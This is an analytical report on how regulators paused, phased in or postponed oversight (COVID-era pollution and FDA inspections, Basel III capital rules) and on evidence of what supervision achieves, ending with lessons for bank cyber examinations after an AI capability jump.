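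Companies also ran 40% fewer smokestack emission tests in March and April than a year earlier. State and local agencies, which do nearly all the government's air-pollution checks, visited less often as well. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021) found that these agencies' on-site checks of the largest polluters fell by 25% in fiscal 2020. Because they did more work off-site, their total checks at all facilities fell by only 2.1%. That total understates the loss because it counts a review of a factory's paperwork the same as a visit.

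### Persico and Johnson's study of pollution and COVID-19

Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson, two researchers at American University, tried to measure what the policy did to air quality and health. In *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), they used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of sites that release toxic chemicals. They compared counties with many such sites to counties with few, before and after the announcement of 26 March. In the 2020 version of the study, "many" meant six or more and "few" meant one to five. This method, called difference in differences, estimates the effect of the policy as

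effect = change in counties with many sites − change in counties with few sites

If the whole country drives less, pollution falls in both groups, and the subtraction removes the shared change. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy.

Persico and Johnson found that pollution rose 11.8% in the more industrial counties relative to other counties. They associated this increase with 53% more COVID-19 cases and 10.6% more deaths.

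Some evidence supports the pollution result. Persico told Grist that the two groups of counties showed no major difference in March of 2017, 2018 or 2019. The counties where pollution rose also had more factories that the EPA had already marked as high-priority violators. A journal rejected the first version after reviewers suggested that sick workers, rather than weaker enforcement, could have caused the extra pollution. The researchers then left out counties that had reported COVID-19 cases before 26 March and got similar results. This answers only part of the objection, because factories in the remaining counties may still have lost staff or contractors in April. The EPA said there was "no support" in the research for blaming its policy.

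The health estimates are much less convincing. Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, estimated that fine particles rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre. Austin et al. (2020) used daily changes in wind direction, which are unrelated to enforcement, and found that one extra microgram raised confirmed cases by about 2%. At that rate, 0.82 micrograms would raise cases by about 1.6%, not 53%. A lasting increase might do more harm than a few bad days, since each infected person can infect others, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

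A more likely explanation is that the virus was already spreading differently in the two groups. The more industrial counties averaged 359,000 people, compared with 47,000 in the others, and were almost five times as densely populated. Persico and Johnson accounted for people's movements, stay-at-home orders and the time since a county's first death, and they repeated the analysis with only densely populated counties in the comparison group. But their 2020 data on cases and deaths began on 22 March, four days before the announcement, which is far too short a period to show that the epidemic was following the same course in both groups.

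The estimates also changed greatly between versions. In 2020 the researchers wrote that each extra microgram nearly doubled the death rate, but the published increase in deaths was 10.6%. The study provides fair evidence that pollution rose where there were more factories, but only weak evidence of how many people became ill as a result.

### Substitute checks and slow recoveries

Some substitute checks fit the danger much better than others. The FDA asked every manufacturer about one methanol test that either existed or did not, so a narrow check was enough. Infection control in a nursing home depends on what staff do all day, and inspectors see little of that on a short visit. The EPA protected drinking water and concentrated on acute threats, but it had no substitute for most of the missing factory readings, so the danger it covered least was slow harm from ordinary air pollution.

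State air-pollution agencies recovered fastest. Their checks of the largest polluters were 16% below normal from April to June 2020 and 9% above normal from July to September. One reason is that these agencies usually do more than the EPA asks. The three that the EPA Office of Inspector General studied closely all said they had still met their commitments for the year. But the recovery was uneven. Over the whole year, checks of large polluters fell by more than 85% in Puerto Rico and more than tripled in North Carolina.

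These agencies also caught up partly by accepting weaker checks. In July 2020 the EPA let them count off-site work towards their commitments, and the number of full evaluations of large polluters done without a visit almost tripled. EPA guidance had reserved off-site evaluations for simple facilities, such as a boiler in an office building, but Georgia used them for wood pellet plants. More than a year later, the EPA had not assessed whether such evaluations were thorough enough. Counting weaker checks as full evaluations can remove a backlog from the figures while some of the inspectors' work remains undone.

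The FDA had less spare capacity and was losing experienced staff. Its foreign inspections had generally been declining since fiscal 2016, which the agency attributed partly to a shortage of investigators, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022). From October 2021 to June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into its main group of about 230 and lost 105. New investigators need two to three years before they can inspect foreign factories alone, and experienced ones must spend time training them. So the FDA could do fewer inspections than before, even with a similar number of staff.

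Travel was the main reason investigators left the FDA. The agency discussed giving them fewer weeks abroad but made no firm plan, because this would immediately reduce the number of inspections. Yet sending tired investigators on more trips to clear a backlog could lead more of them to quit.

The postponed inspections also distorted the FDA's later priorities. The number of factories it had never inspected, or had not inspected for five years, grew during the pause. Visiting them left less time for the factories its risk model ranked as most dangerous. In fiscal 2024 the FDA planned shorter inspections at some low-risk factories, and the share of planned surveillance inspections at riskier ones rose for the first time since the pandemic began. In November 2024, GAO reported that the backlog was still affecting which factories the FDA chose to inspect.

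## Basel III: new capital rules phased in and postponed

The inspection agencies of 2020 had to change dates they had already set. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts global standards for banks, had planned further ahead. For Basel III, its reform after the 2008 financial crisis, it published long timetables before the new requirements began. Regulators largely kept to the first timetable. They have repeatedly postponed the later one, at first because of the pandemic and then mostly because they were waiting for each other.

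### Why the requirements rose in steps

A bank's capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. If a company loan counts in full and a safe mortgage counts for a third of its value, a bank with €60 million of company loans and €120 million of mortgages has €100 million of risk-weighted assets. With a minimum of 8%, it needs €8 million of capital.

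A bank with too little capital can raise more or shrink. Suppose its capital is 5% of its risk-weighted assets and must reach 7%. If it keeps profits equal to 0.5% of those assets each year, it will get there in four years. It could instead cut its risk-weighted assets by about 29%, which is faster but means refusing or selling many loans. If every bank did this in a weak economy, the reform would deepen the slump. WilmerHale's *Basel III Capital Standards Are Announced* explains that the long phase-in was meant to let banks raise capital without lending less, and was also needed to get all the G20 countries to agree. The political reason is relevant to the later postponements, because countries that accept a rule only on a slow timetable may well ask for more time.

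### The capital conservation buffer, 2016 to 2019

The capital conservation buffer is a layer of common equity, the highest-quality capital, on top of a minimum of 4.5%. A bank may use the buffer to absorb losses, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt it. The Saudi central bank, SAMA, reproduces the global timetable in its rulebook:

| From 1 January | Buffer | Minimum common equity plus buffer |
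|---|---|---|
| 2015 | None | 4.5% |
| 2016 | 0.625% | 5.125% |
| 2017 | 1.25% | 5.75% |
| 2018 | 1.875% | 6.375% |
| 2019 | 2.5% | 7.0% |

For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, each step meant another €625 million of common equity. The committee announced the steps in September 2010, giving banks more than five years' notice of the first one. The committee's decisions have no legal force, so each country had to adopt the timetable itself. The UK, for example, wrote the capital conservation buffer percentages for 2016, 2017 and 2018 into law.

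### The output floor

Large banks may use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, and these usually produce lower figures than the regulators' standard method. After the crisis the Basel Committee found a "worrying degree of variability" in the results, as the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) recalls in *PS1/26* (2026). Two banks could hold similar loans and report quite different risks. The output floor limits the benefit of modelling:

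risk-weighted assets = max(internal-model figure, floor percentage × standardised figure)

Suppose a bank's model gives risk-weighted assets of 50 and the standard method gives 100. A 50% floor also comes to 50, so it changes nothing, and an 8% capital requirement is 4.0. A 72.5% floor raises risk-weighted assets to 72.5 and the requirement to 5.8, which is 45% more capital for the same loans.

During the phase-in, the Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* also lets supervisors cap the floor's effect at 25% of a bank's own figure. For this bank, the cap is 62.5, which equates to 5.0 of capital.

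| Original date (1 January) | Date after the 2020 deferral | Floor | 8% requirement | With the optional cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2023 | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 55% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 60% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 65% | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 2026 | 2027 | 70% | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 2027 | 2028 | 72.5% | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Extra relief, such as the cap, can spoil a phase-in. The bank's requirement would never rise by more than 0.4 in a year without the cap, but the cap keeps it unchanged for a year and it then jumps by 0.8 when the cap ends. A bank facing such a jump has a strong reason to lobby for keeping the cap.

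The floor affects only banks whose models give much lower figures than the standard method. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reported the committee's estimate that the floor would set the capital requirement at almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

### The deferral of March 2020

On 27 March 2020 the central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee postponed the last Basel III standards by a year. These included the output floor and new rules for market risk, the danger that the shares, bonds or derivatives a bank trades will lose value. BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020) attributes the delay to "operational capacity", since banks and supervisors needed their staff to respond to the pandemic. The governors did not expect the delay to weaken banks' capital, because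 the postponed standards were meant to complement earlier ones that stayed in force.

This relief was reasonable because the same specialists would have had to both rebuild a bank's risk calculations and estimate its pandemic losses. The governors also gave every postponed standard a new date, and delayed both the start and the end of the floor's phase-in by one year.

But the largest markets missed the new date of 1 January 2023. In 2020, HM Treasury and the PRA promised to work towards a British timetable consistent with the one-year delay. The British rules are now due to start in January 2027, four years after the deferred date. The EU began applying most of the standards in January 2025, and the United States has not adopted them.

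### Waiting for the United States

The EU's later delays were about competitiveness, not the pandemic. Its banking law of 2024 let the European Commission postpone the market-risk rules by up to two years if other countries fell behind. The Commission used the full two years, moving the start from January 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, announced the second delay in *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025). She said the EU "shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom" but had to keep its banks competitive.

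After its power to postpone ran out, the Commission used another power in June 2026 to adopt temporary changes that would soften the rules from January 2027 until the end of 2029, the longest period the law allows. The main change is an optional multiplier for banks whose requirement would rise, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) describes as a way to offset the increase. If the new rules raised a bank's requirement from 10 to 12, a multiplier of about 0.83 would bring it back to 10. So the rules will formally start on time, but some banks' capital requirements will rise little or not at all for three years.

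The multiplier doesn't reduce the workload of overworked staff. The bank has to recalculate it every three months using its current methods, so it presumably has to keep running the old calculation alongside the new one. Other parts of the act do reduce work, such as letting banks run their internal models weekly instead of daily.

The UK postponed the whole package. In January 2025 the PRA moved the start from 2026 to 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans as well as competitiveness and growth. But it kept the date of full implementation at 1 January 2030 by shortening the transition. Its two latest delays, totalling a year and a half, cut the transition from four and a half years to three. This is better than moving the whole timetable back, because a bank that does nothing during the delay has to adjust faster afterwards.

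The PRA also paused "until further notice" a collection of data from banks that was due on 31 March 2025. The Bank of England used the same phrase in 2020 for a liquidity exercise that it never resumed, but the PRA's collection resumed because it was needed for the new rules. ACCA's *UK's new Basel 3.1 capital accord* gives the later deadline as 31 March 2026 and calls the collection a "rehearsal" for the rules.

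In the United States, the delay had domestic causes. Regulators proposed their version in 2023, with much higher capital requirements, and it failed because Congress, the banks and some within the Fed opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). In March 2026 they proposed a milder version, which Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* called "a major win for Wall Street". The agencies said it would better align capital with risk while keeping banks safe (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026). The new proposal leaves out the output floor and has no start date, but Debevoise (2026) notes that the agencies asked for public comment on timing.

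| Rules | Stated reason for the latest delay | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, market risk | Fair competition with foreign banks | Due in January 2027, with relief planned until the end of 2029 |
| EU, output floor | No delay since it began in 2025 | Phase-in under way, while regulators debate permanent relief |
| UK, whole package | American uncertainty, competitiveness, growth | Final rules due in January 2027, with internal models for market risk following in 2028 |
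| US, whole package | None of this kind, since the 2023 proposal failed | Fed vote expected in December |

Michelle Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to adopt its rules by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported. In August, the European Parliament and the member states were still examining the EU's relief, according to *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026). They had up to six months from June to object, and it is unclear whether they did.

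### Two kinds of delay

An emergency delay should end when staff are free again, but a delay to match other countries lasts until those countries act. The regulator granting the delay cannot control when that happens, and the delay may make it less likely. If the UK and EU wait for the United States, American banks lose nothing by resisting the rules at home. Other countries might also respond to the American departures from Basel III by relaxing their own rules, as Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* warned.

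Still, there is some case for matching other countries on derivatives trading, which moves easily across borders. If an EU bank must hold more capital for a trade than its American rival, the customer may go to the rival, and the risk stays in the financial system under a weaker rule. This argument has little force for local lending such as mortgages. The EU was therefore right to confine its delays to market risk. The UK could have done the same, since the PRA itself cites the cross-border nature of trading as its reason for aligning that part of the rules with other countries.

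Waiting also made the market-risk rules harder to apply. A bank using an internal model needs many observed prices for what it trades, often from outside data suppliers, to keep its capital requirement low. According to the Commission, suppliers had developed few of these data services because so few banks worldwide had adopted the new models, and the lack of data raised the capital that the models required. The higher requirement then became one of the arguments for more relief.

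The lack of a start date causes problems even for banks that welcome the delay. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that risk teams without a deadline would struggle to get the resources to begin. A manager who wants 50 programmers to work on a rule with no start date will usually lose them to a project due in June.

Temporary relief has also created pressure for permanent relief. The Commission planned to start work in 2026 on permanent changes to the market-risk rules (Wilkes (2026), *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). The output floor is under similar pressure, partly because the American proposal omits it, which left the EU with difficult choices (Wilkes (2026), *Europe’s next chore*). EU law softens the floor for certain loans during the transition. France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes, while those in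 Finland and the Netherlands object (Wilkes (2026), *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). Of the options that Walker (2026) compared in *Rewriting the output floor*, making the transitional relief permanent would cut capital requirements the most by 2033. The leverage-ratio relief of 2020 expired on schedule partly because banks could manage without it, whereas relief that lasts eight years gives them time to build their business around it.

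### How banks behaved during the phase-ins

Many banks met the final requirements of the first timetable years early. At the end of 2015, the day before the conservation buffer began, the Spanish bank BBVA had a common equity ratio of 12.1% under the rules then in force and 10.3% on a "fully loaded" basis, calculated as if every phase-in had already finished (BBVA's *Regulatory environment in 2015*). The general standard for 2019 was 7%, plus a surcharge for banks of BBVA's importance. The Basel Committee's monitoring showed that all the large international banks in its sample met the final 7% by June 2015.

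The gap between BBVA's two ratios came from transitional rules. One of them phased in the deduction of items that absorb losses poorly, such as some tax credits that have value only if the bank makes profits. Under the global timetable, banks deducted 20% of these items from common equity in 2014, 40% in 2015, and so on up to 100% in 2018. A bank with 12 of common equity and 3 of such items would have reported 10.8 in 2015, but only 9 once the deduction applied in full.

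If the bank published both figures, investors could see the 9 as well as the 10.8. A bank far below the final standard might have to issue new shares, which would reduce the value of existing ones, so shareholders had reason to worry years before the regulator did. This probably explains part of the early compliance. But supervisors were also running stress tests and setting higher requirements for individual banks, and after 2008 many managers wanted more capital anyway, so we can't conclude that disclosure alone caused banks to comply early. Their early compliance does show that a long timetable need not mean late action.

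Regulators also required disclosure before compliance elsewhere. Banks had to publish their leverage ratio from 2015, three years before the global timetable made it a binding requirement. The EU first introduced the market-risk rules as a reporting duty, so that supervisors could monitor banks' preparations. For the output floor, Walker (2025) could report in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* that EU banks' risk-weighted assets would rise by 8% on average by 2033.

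Research on how banks raise their capital ratios supports giving them time. *Banks and capital requirements* (Cohen and Scatigna, 2016) studied 94 large banks in the years after the crisis. Most of the increase in their risk-weighted ratios came from retained profits, and on average the banks kept expanding their lending.

A much shorter deadline had a different result. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority told a group of large banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9% by the following June. It had chosen the banks by their size within each country, so *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) could compare them with banks of similar size in other countries that were not subject to the requirement. The chosen banks raised their ratios by cutting risk-weighted assets, not by adding equity, and companies that depended on them for credit grew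 more slowly. The designers of the long phase-in had feared that banks would respond this way. The eight-month deadline may not be the only cause, because the euro debt crisis made it expensive to issue new shares at the time.

### Expected credit losses

The transition to a new accounting rule also used two figures side by side. Until 2018, banks in Europe generally recorded a loss on a loan only after something had gone wrong, such as a missed payment. The international accounting standard IFRS 9 then required them to set money aside for expected losses. This reduced their capital at once, even though their borrowers' ability to repay had not worsened.

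An EU regulation of December 2017 let banks add back part of the reduction when they calculated their capital ratios. The share was 95% in 2018, 85% in 2019, 70% in 2020, 50% in 2021 and 25% in 2022. Banks that used the relief also had to publish their ratios without it.

For example, a bank with 12 of capital and 100 of risk-weighted assets has a full capital ratio of 10% if expected losses reduce its capital by 2. With the relief, it could report 11.9% in 2018 and 10.5% in 2022. The relief gave such a bank time to rebuild its capital, and anyone could still look up the full ratio.

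When the pandemic came, banks suddenly had to expect far more losses. In June 2020 the EU let them add certain new provisions back to their capital, in full for 2020 and 2021 and then in a falling share until the end of 2024. Again they had to publish their ratios without the relief. This was much better than telling banks to record smaller losses, which would have hidden the damage from both supervisors and investors. But a bank that investors already distrust may get little benefit from the relief if they look only at the lower ratio.

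### Capital rules and a capability shock

Some of this would apply to security work after a jump in AI capabilities. A bank may need years to replace its outdated computer systems. A supervisor could require it to replace a quarter of the critical ones by the end of the first year, half by the end of the second, and so on, and to report how many remain. Managers could then plan budgets and hiring, and the supervisor would notice a bank falling behind long before the final deadline. If an emergency interrupted the work, the supervisor could use the British method and postpone the next deadline but keep the final one.

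The comparison fails for urgent repairs, because attackers can strike before the deadline. AI cyber capabilities would grow almost sixfold between two yearly steps at the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026. The requirement also changes over time. The Basel Committee could name 7% in 2010 as the figure for 2019, but nobody in 2026 can say how fast a bank will have to install security updates in 2030.

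Partial progress also protects a bank less when it is repairing servers than when it is building capital. Half of the final capital buffer gives half of the protection against losses, but a bank that has repaired half of its internet-facing servers may be hardly safer than before, since an attacker can use one of the others. The most exposed systems should therefore all have the same short deadline, and phased deadlines make sense only for the slower work behind them.

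Basel III's public disclosure is harder to copy because publishing a bank's count of unrepaired systems could help criminals choose targets, whereas publishing a low capital ratio warns investors. Banks could report their counts privately to their supervisor, which could publish averages. Investors couldn't then identify the slowest banks, so the pressure that may have hurried BBVA and others would have to come from the supervisor.

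## What inspections achieve: Texas thrifts and two randomised trials

A supervisor's pressure matters only if it changes what firms do. This is hard to measure because supervisors examine weak banks more often, so banks with many examinations also tend to have many bad loans. A simple comparison could make examinations look useless or even harmful. Researchers therefore look for cases in which something other than a firm's condition determined how closely supervisors watched it, such as an office move, a size limit in the law or a random draw.

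### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

Thrifts, also called savings and loan associations, are American lenders that traditionally used people's savings to finance home loans. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The Little Rock bank covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas, mainly for the better air connections, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally had no more than three thrifts.

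Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment because the reason for it was unrelated to the thrifts' condition. Examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the district but held steady nationally. The real loss was larger, since most of the remaining examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days. The examiners who stayed checked thrifts' books against the rules but could not demand that a thrift write down a bad loan. The supervisors who left had been the ones who judged loans and managers and asked boards for corrections. Oversight stayed weak for at least two years, partly because new staff needed training.

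The researchers compared the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with those in the rest of the country, before and after the move. Both groups followed the same federal rules. The main measure was the share of assets in commercial property, land development, construction and certain subsidiaries. Congress had only recently allowed thrifts into most of these areas, and few managers knew them well. In the year before the move, the share followed parallel trends in the two groups.

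After the move, the share rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the Dallas district on average, and by the end of 1985 the difference exceeded 7 points. Thrifts there also grew 15% to 21% more than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they used accounting items such as goodwill more. Without these items, their capital ratio fell by about one point relative to other thrifts. The average thrift at the time had about $3.5 million of capital for every $100 million of assets, so if it put another $7 million into risky property and lost half of it, it would have no capital left.

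In early 1986 the other districts promised 250 examiners and supervisors for six weeks of intensive examinations in the Dallas district. Many thrifts had their first comprehensive examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76% over the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the outside staff arrived, even though they had no previous knowledge of the thrifts.

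### Oil prices and the cost of failures

Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, which lost much of its value in the mid-1980s, so thrifts there might have got into trouble anyway. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared thrifts in Arkansas with those in Missouri, which was in another district. Neither state produced much oil, but the Arkansas thrifts still took more risk. Commercial banks were an even better test because they faced the same local economy as the thrifts but had different supervisors. Banks in the Dallas district that resembled its thrifts showed no such increase in risk.

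The estimate of the cost is less certain. The researchers measured the effect of risky property and weak capital on failures outside the district, then applied the result to the extra risk inside it. They estimated that the loss of supervision raised the probability of failure by about 5 percentage points, from a base of 26%, which meant roughly 24 more failures. Those failures cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion, or over $10 billion in 2018 dollars.

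A 5-point increase produces 24 failures if there are about 480 thrifts, so the calculation seems to include the district's state-chartered thrifts, although the researchers measured the extra risk only at federal ones. On the other hand, it leaves out the extra cost of failures that would have happened anyway. Failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier. Supervisors had let them run up losses for longer, and each failure cost more relative to the thrift's size.

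Thrifts were also unusually tempted to gamble, because they had new powers and so little capital that their owners would lose little if a risky loan failed. Kandrac and Schlusche argue that modern supervisors should still matter, because supervision made a difference even under what many considered "the most ineffectual supervisor in the United States" (quoted in Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left*, 2020). This is a good argument that less supervision leads to more risk, but it is little help in estimating how much more, because a well-capitalised bank has less reason to gamble while its supervisor is away. Hirtle and Kovner's review of the wider research, *Bank Supervision* (2020), also found that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking.

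### Banks on either side of a size limit

The Dallas district lost nearly all its supervisors, while most relief only makes banks wait longer for an examination. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied this smaller change. The size limit below which well-run banks can wait 18 months between examinations instead of 12 was $250 million for most of the decade before 2006, when Congress raised it to $500 million. A bank with $240 million of assets is much like one with $260 million, but on average the researchers found that banks just below the limit waited 98 days longer between examinations. They could therefore estimate

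effect of one more day = jump in bad loans at the limit ÷ jump in days between examinations at the limit

They used data on about 7,500 banks from 1994 to 2012 and controlled for the general effect of bank size. The table gives their estimates of the effect of shortening the gap between examinations by 100 days.

| Measure | Average | Effect of a gap 100 days shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans, share of all loans | About 1% | 0.64 points lower |
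| Loans written off, share of all loans | About 0.4% | 0.09 points lower |
| Money set aside for loan losses, share of all loans | About 0.4% | 0.16 points lower |
| Return on equity | About 12% | 1.68 points higher |

A simple comparison of the same banks misleadingly showed almost no effect. Two years later the effect on profits had disappeared, but bad loans were still 0.43 points lower.

These effects are surprisingly large. If an examination three months earlier really removed more than half of a typical bank's bad loans, few investments would benefit a bank more. Part of the effect may come from the financial crisis, because banks between $250 million and $500 million moved to the longer cycle in 2006 and 2007, just before many property loans failed. The researchers allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same year, but the estimates could still be distorted if the crisis hit these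 banks harder than smaller ones.

In *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, Emmons (2012) called the method clever but noted that the study provides no evidence about large American banks. He also asked why bankers complain so much about examinations that improve their results. One possible answer is that managers do the work while shareholders get much of the benefit. In *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, Bisetti (2017) studied an unexpected cut in the Fed's off-site surveillance. The affected banks' market value fell by 7% relative to book value, and they did more to manage their reported earnings. Shareholders apparently valued the Fed as a check on managers.

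When regulators extended the longer cycle to banks of up to $3 billion in 2018, they said it "should not appreciably increase" the risk of failure, ABA Banking Journal reported. They may be right, because a bank can have more bad loans without failing, but Rezende and Wu's results suggest that the longer cycle does some harm. The limit is now $6 billion, twelve times the highest that Rezende and Wu studied. The harm probably also depends on the economy, since the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported in 2020 that closer supervision brings larger benefits in downturns than in normal times.

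### Extra inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of extra factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as its rules required. According to J-PAL's description of the same title, they randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections and the other 479 to a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another inspection in each later quarter, or about three inspections a year.

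The programme more than doubled the number of inspections. In an earlier version of their paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants that received the extra visits were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But their compliance improved only slightly.

The researchers think this is because the regulator was already sending its inspectors to the right places. When inspectors chose for themselves, they visited the plants they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. The extra random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the chosen ones. Using a model of the regulator's choices, Duflo and colleagues estimated that chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The trial did not test this estimate directly, because it left the regulator's own inspections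 in place. The regulator also had poor information about pollution, so its targeting, though good, could have been better.

### Random safety inspections in California

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) seems to contradict the Indian study. It compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

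The random choice matters because safety agencies often inspect a workplace after an accident or an unusually bad year. Injuries would probably fall the next year even without an inspection, but in a simple before-and-after comparison that fall would look like an effect of the inspection. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that more careful studies can also be highly inaccurate if they don't use random selection.

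Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers detected no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. With only 818 workplaces, they could have missed a small effect, but the result is good evidence that inspections don't seriously damage businesses.

### Why random visits worked in one place and not the other

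The Gujarat trial added visits to an existing programme in which inspectors went wherever they thought necessary, whereas the California trial compared workplaces that had a random inspection with workplaces that did not. If the first visit finds the most obvious problems, an additional one will usually achieve less.

The results also depend on how the harm is distributed. Suppose 10 of 100 plants exceed a pollution limit by 100 tonnes each and the other 90 exceed it by 10 tonnes each, and an inspection makes any plant cut its excess by a tenth. Visiting one of the worst ten removes 10 tonnes, but visiting a plant chosen at random removes only 1.9 tonnes on average (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1). If all the plants exceeded the limit by the same amount, random visits would remove as much as targeted ones. Gujarat seems to have been closer to the first case because of its extreme polluters, while hazards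 such as dangerous machines and slippery floors are probably spread over many ordinary workplaces.

Firms' motives probably differed too. A factory saves money by leaving its filters off, and its managers know they are off, so an inspector has to threaten them with a penalty. The regulator often reserves its harshest penalties for the worst plants. A workshop owner may not have noticed that a saw lacks a guard, and will have to pay if it injures someone, so an inspector can help just by pointing out the problem.

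### Choosing where to send inspectors

Oversight bodies that cannot visit everyone need to know which visits prevent the most harm. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied this at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal counterpart of California's agency. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, OSHA's programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and chose some of them at random for inspection.

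Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction, which implies that a typical workplace on the list would otherwise have had about 27. The researchers then used machine learning to predict where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries could have prevented nearly as many.

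This is encouraging for supervisors doing triage, who rarely know how much a visit would improve a particular firm but can often estimate how much danger it is in. Ranking firms by danger seems to work almost as well as ranking them by how much a visit would help. The estimate assumes that employers would not change their behaviour under the new system, but some safe workplaces might become less careful if they learned that they would never see an inspector. OSHA would also need to keep some random inspections to check whether its predictions still worked.

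Bank supervisors face a similar choice in dividing their hours among banks. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) used records of the hours that Fed staff spent on each bank to estimate how supervision affects risk. Larger banks received more hours, but fewer per dollar of assets, because some of the work is much the same at any bank. After 2008 the Fed moved hours towards the largest banks, and the researchers estimate that this increased average risk across all banks.

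The Fed may still have been right, since the failure of one giant bank can do more damage than that of many small ones. But the finding shows that moving staff to a new priority does harm at the firms they leave. The harm is greatest when staff are already overstretched, as Eisenbach and colleagues found they were around the financial crisis. All these estimates depend on a model in which the researchers infer the Fed's priorities from how it used its staff, so they are less direct than trial results.

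Bank supervisors seem to know which banks are in financial trouble. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that supervisors anticipated most failures with high accuracy, and that stricter supervision made weak banks recognise losses sooner and pay smaller dividends. This supports the Fed's decision in 2020 to keep examining poorly rated banks while it paused most other examinations.

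### What applies to a short pause

The pause of May 2026, which reportedly covered only some examinations on one subject, is unlikely to cause failures on the scale of the 1980s. The Dallas case is more useful as a guide to timing. Risky property reached an extra 7 percentage points of assets about nine quarters after the move, or roughly 0.8 points a quarter if the increase was steady. A bank that expects examiners back in three months has little time or reason to change its business, but it has more of both if the pause has no known end. The blitz of 1986 also suggests that a burst of examinations after a pause can stop further deterioration, though it cannot undo loans banks have already made.

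Rezende and Wu's estimates probably don't apply directly to a one-quarter pause, although the 98-day delay they studied is about as long. The small banks in their study faced that delay in every cycle and knew that they would, so a single delay should do less harm. The study also measured bad loans, which may be a poor guide to computer security.

Much of what a cyber examination finds is probably more like the unguarded saw than the switched-off filter. A bank gains nothing from a forgotten server with an old flaw, and will usually repair it once somebody notices. Pausing examinations would barely weaken the bank's motive to fix the server, but the flaw could go unnoticed for longer. A bank that deliberately spends too little on security is more like the polluter, and the threat of an examination matters to it. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that banks took more risk after examiners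 were unexpectedly lenient with them. A bank that mistakes a pause for leniency might do the same.

The Gujarat trial seems to support pausing routine checks and keeping the ones that inspectors choose themselves, but this works only if inspectors know where the worst problems are. Supervisors can foresee financial failures because they have years of relevant figures, but after a capability shock, last year's examination may reveal little about which banks a new AI model could break into. A few cyber tests at randomly chosen banks would be worth keeping during a pause, because they could reveal weaknesses that supervisors did not know to look for.

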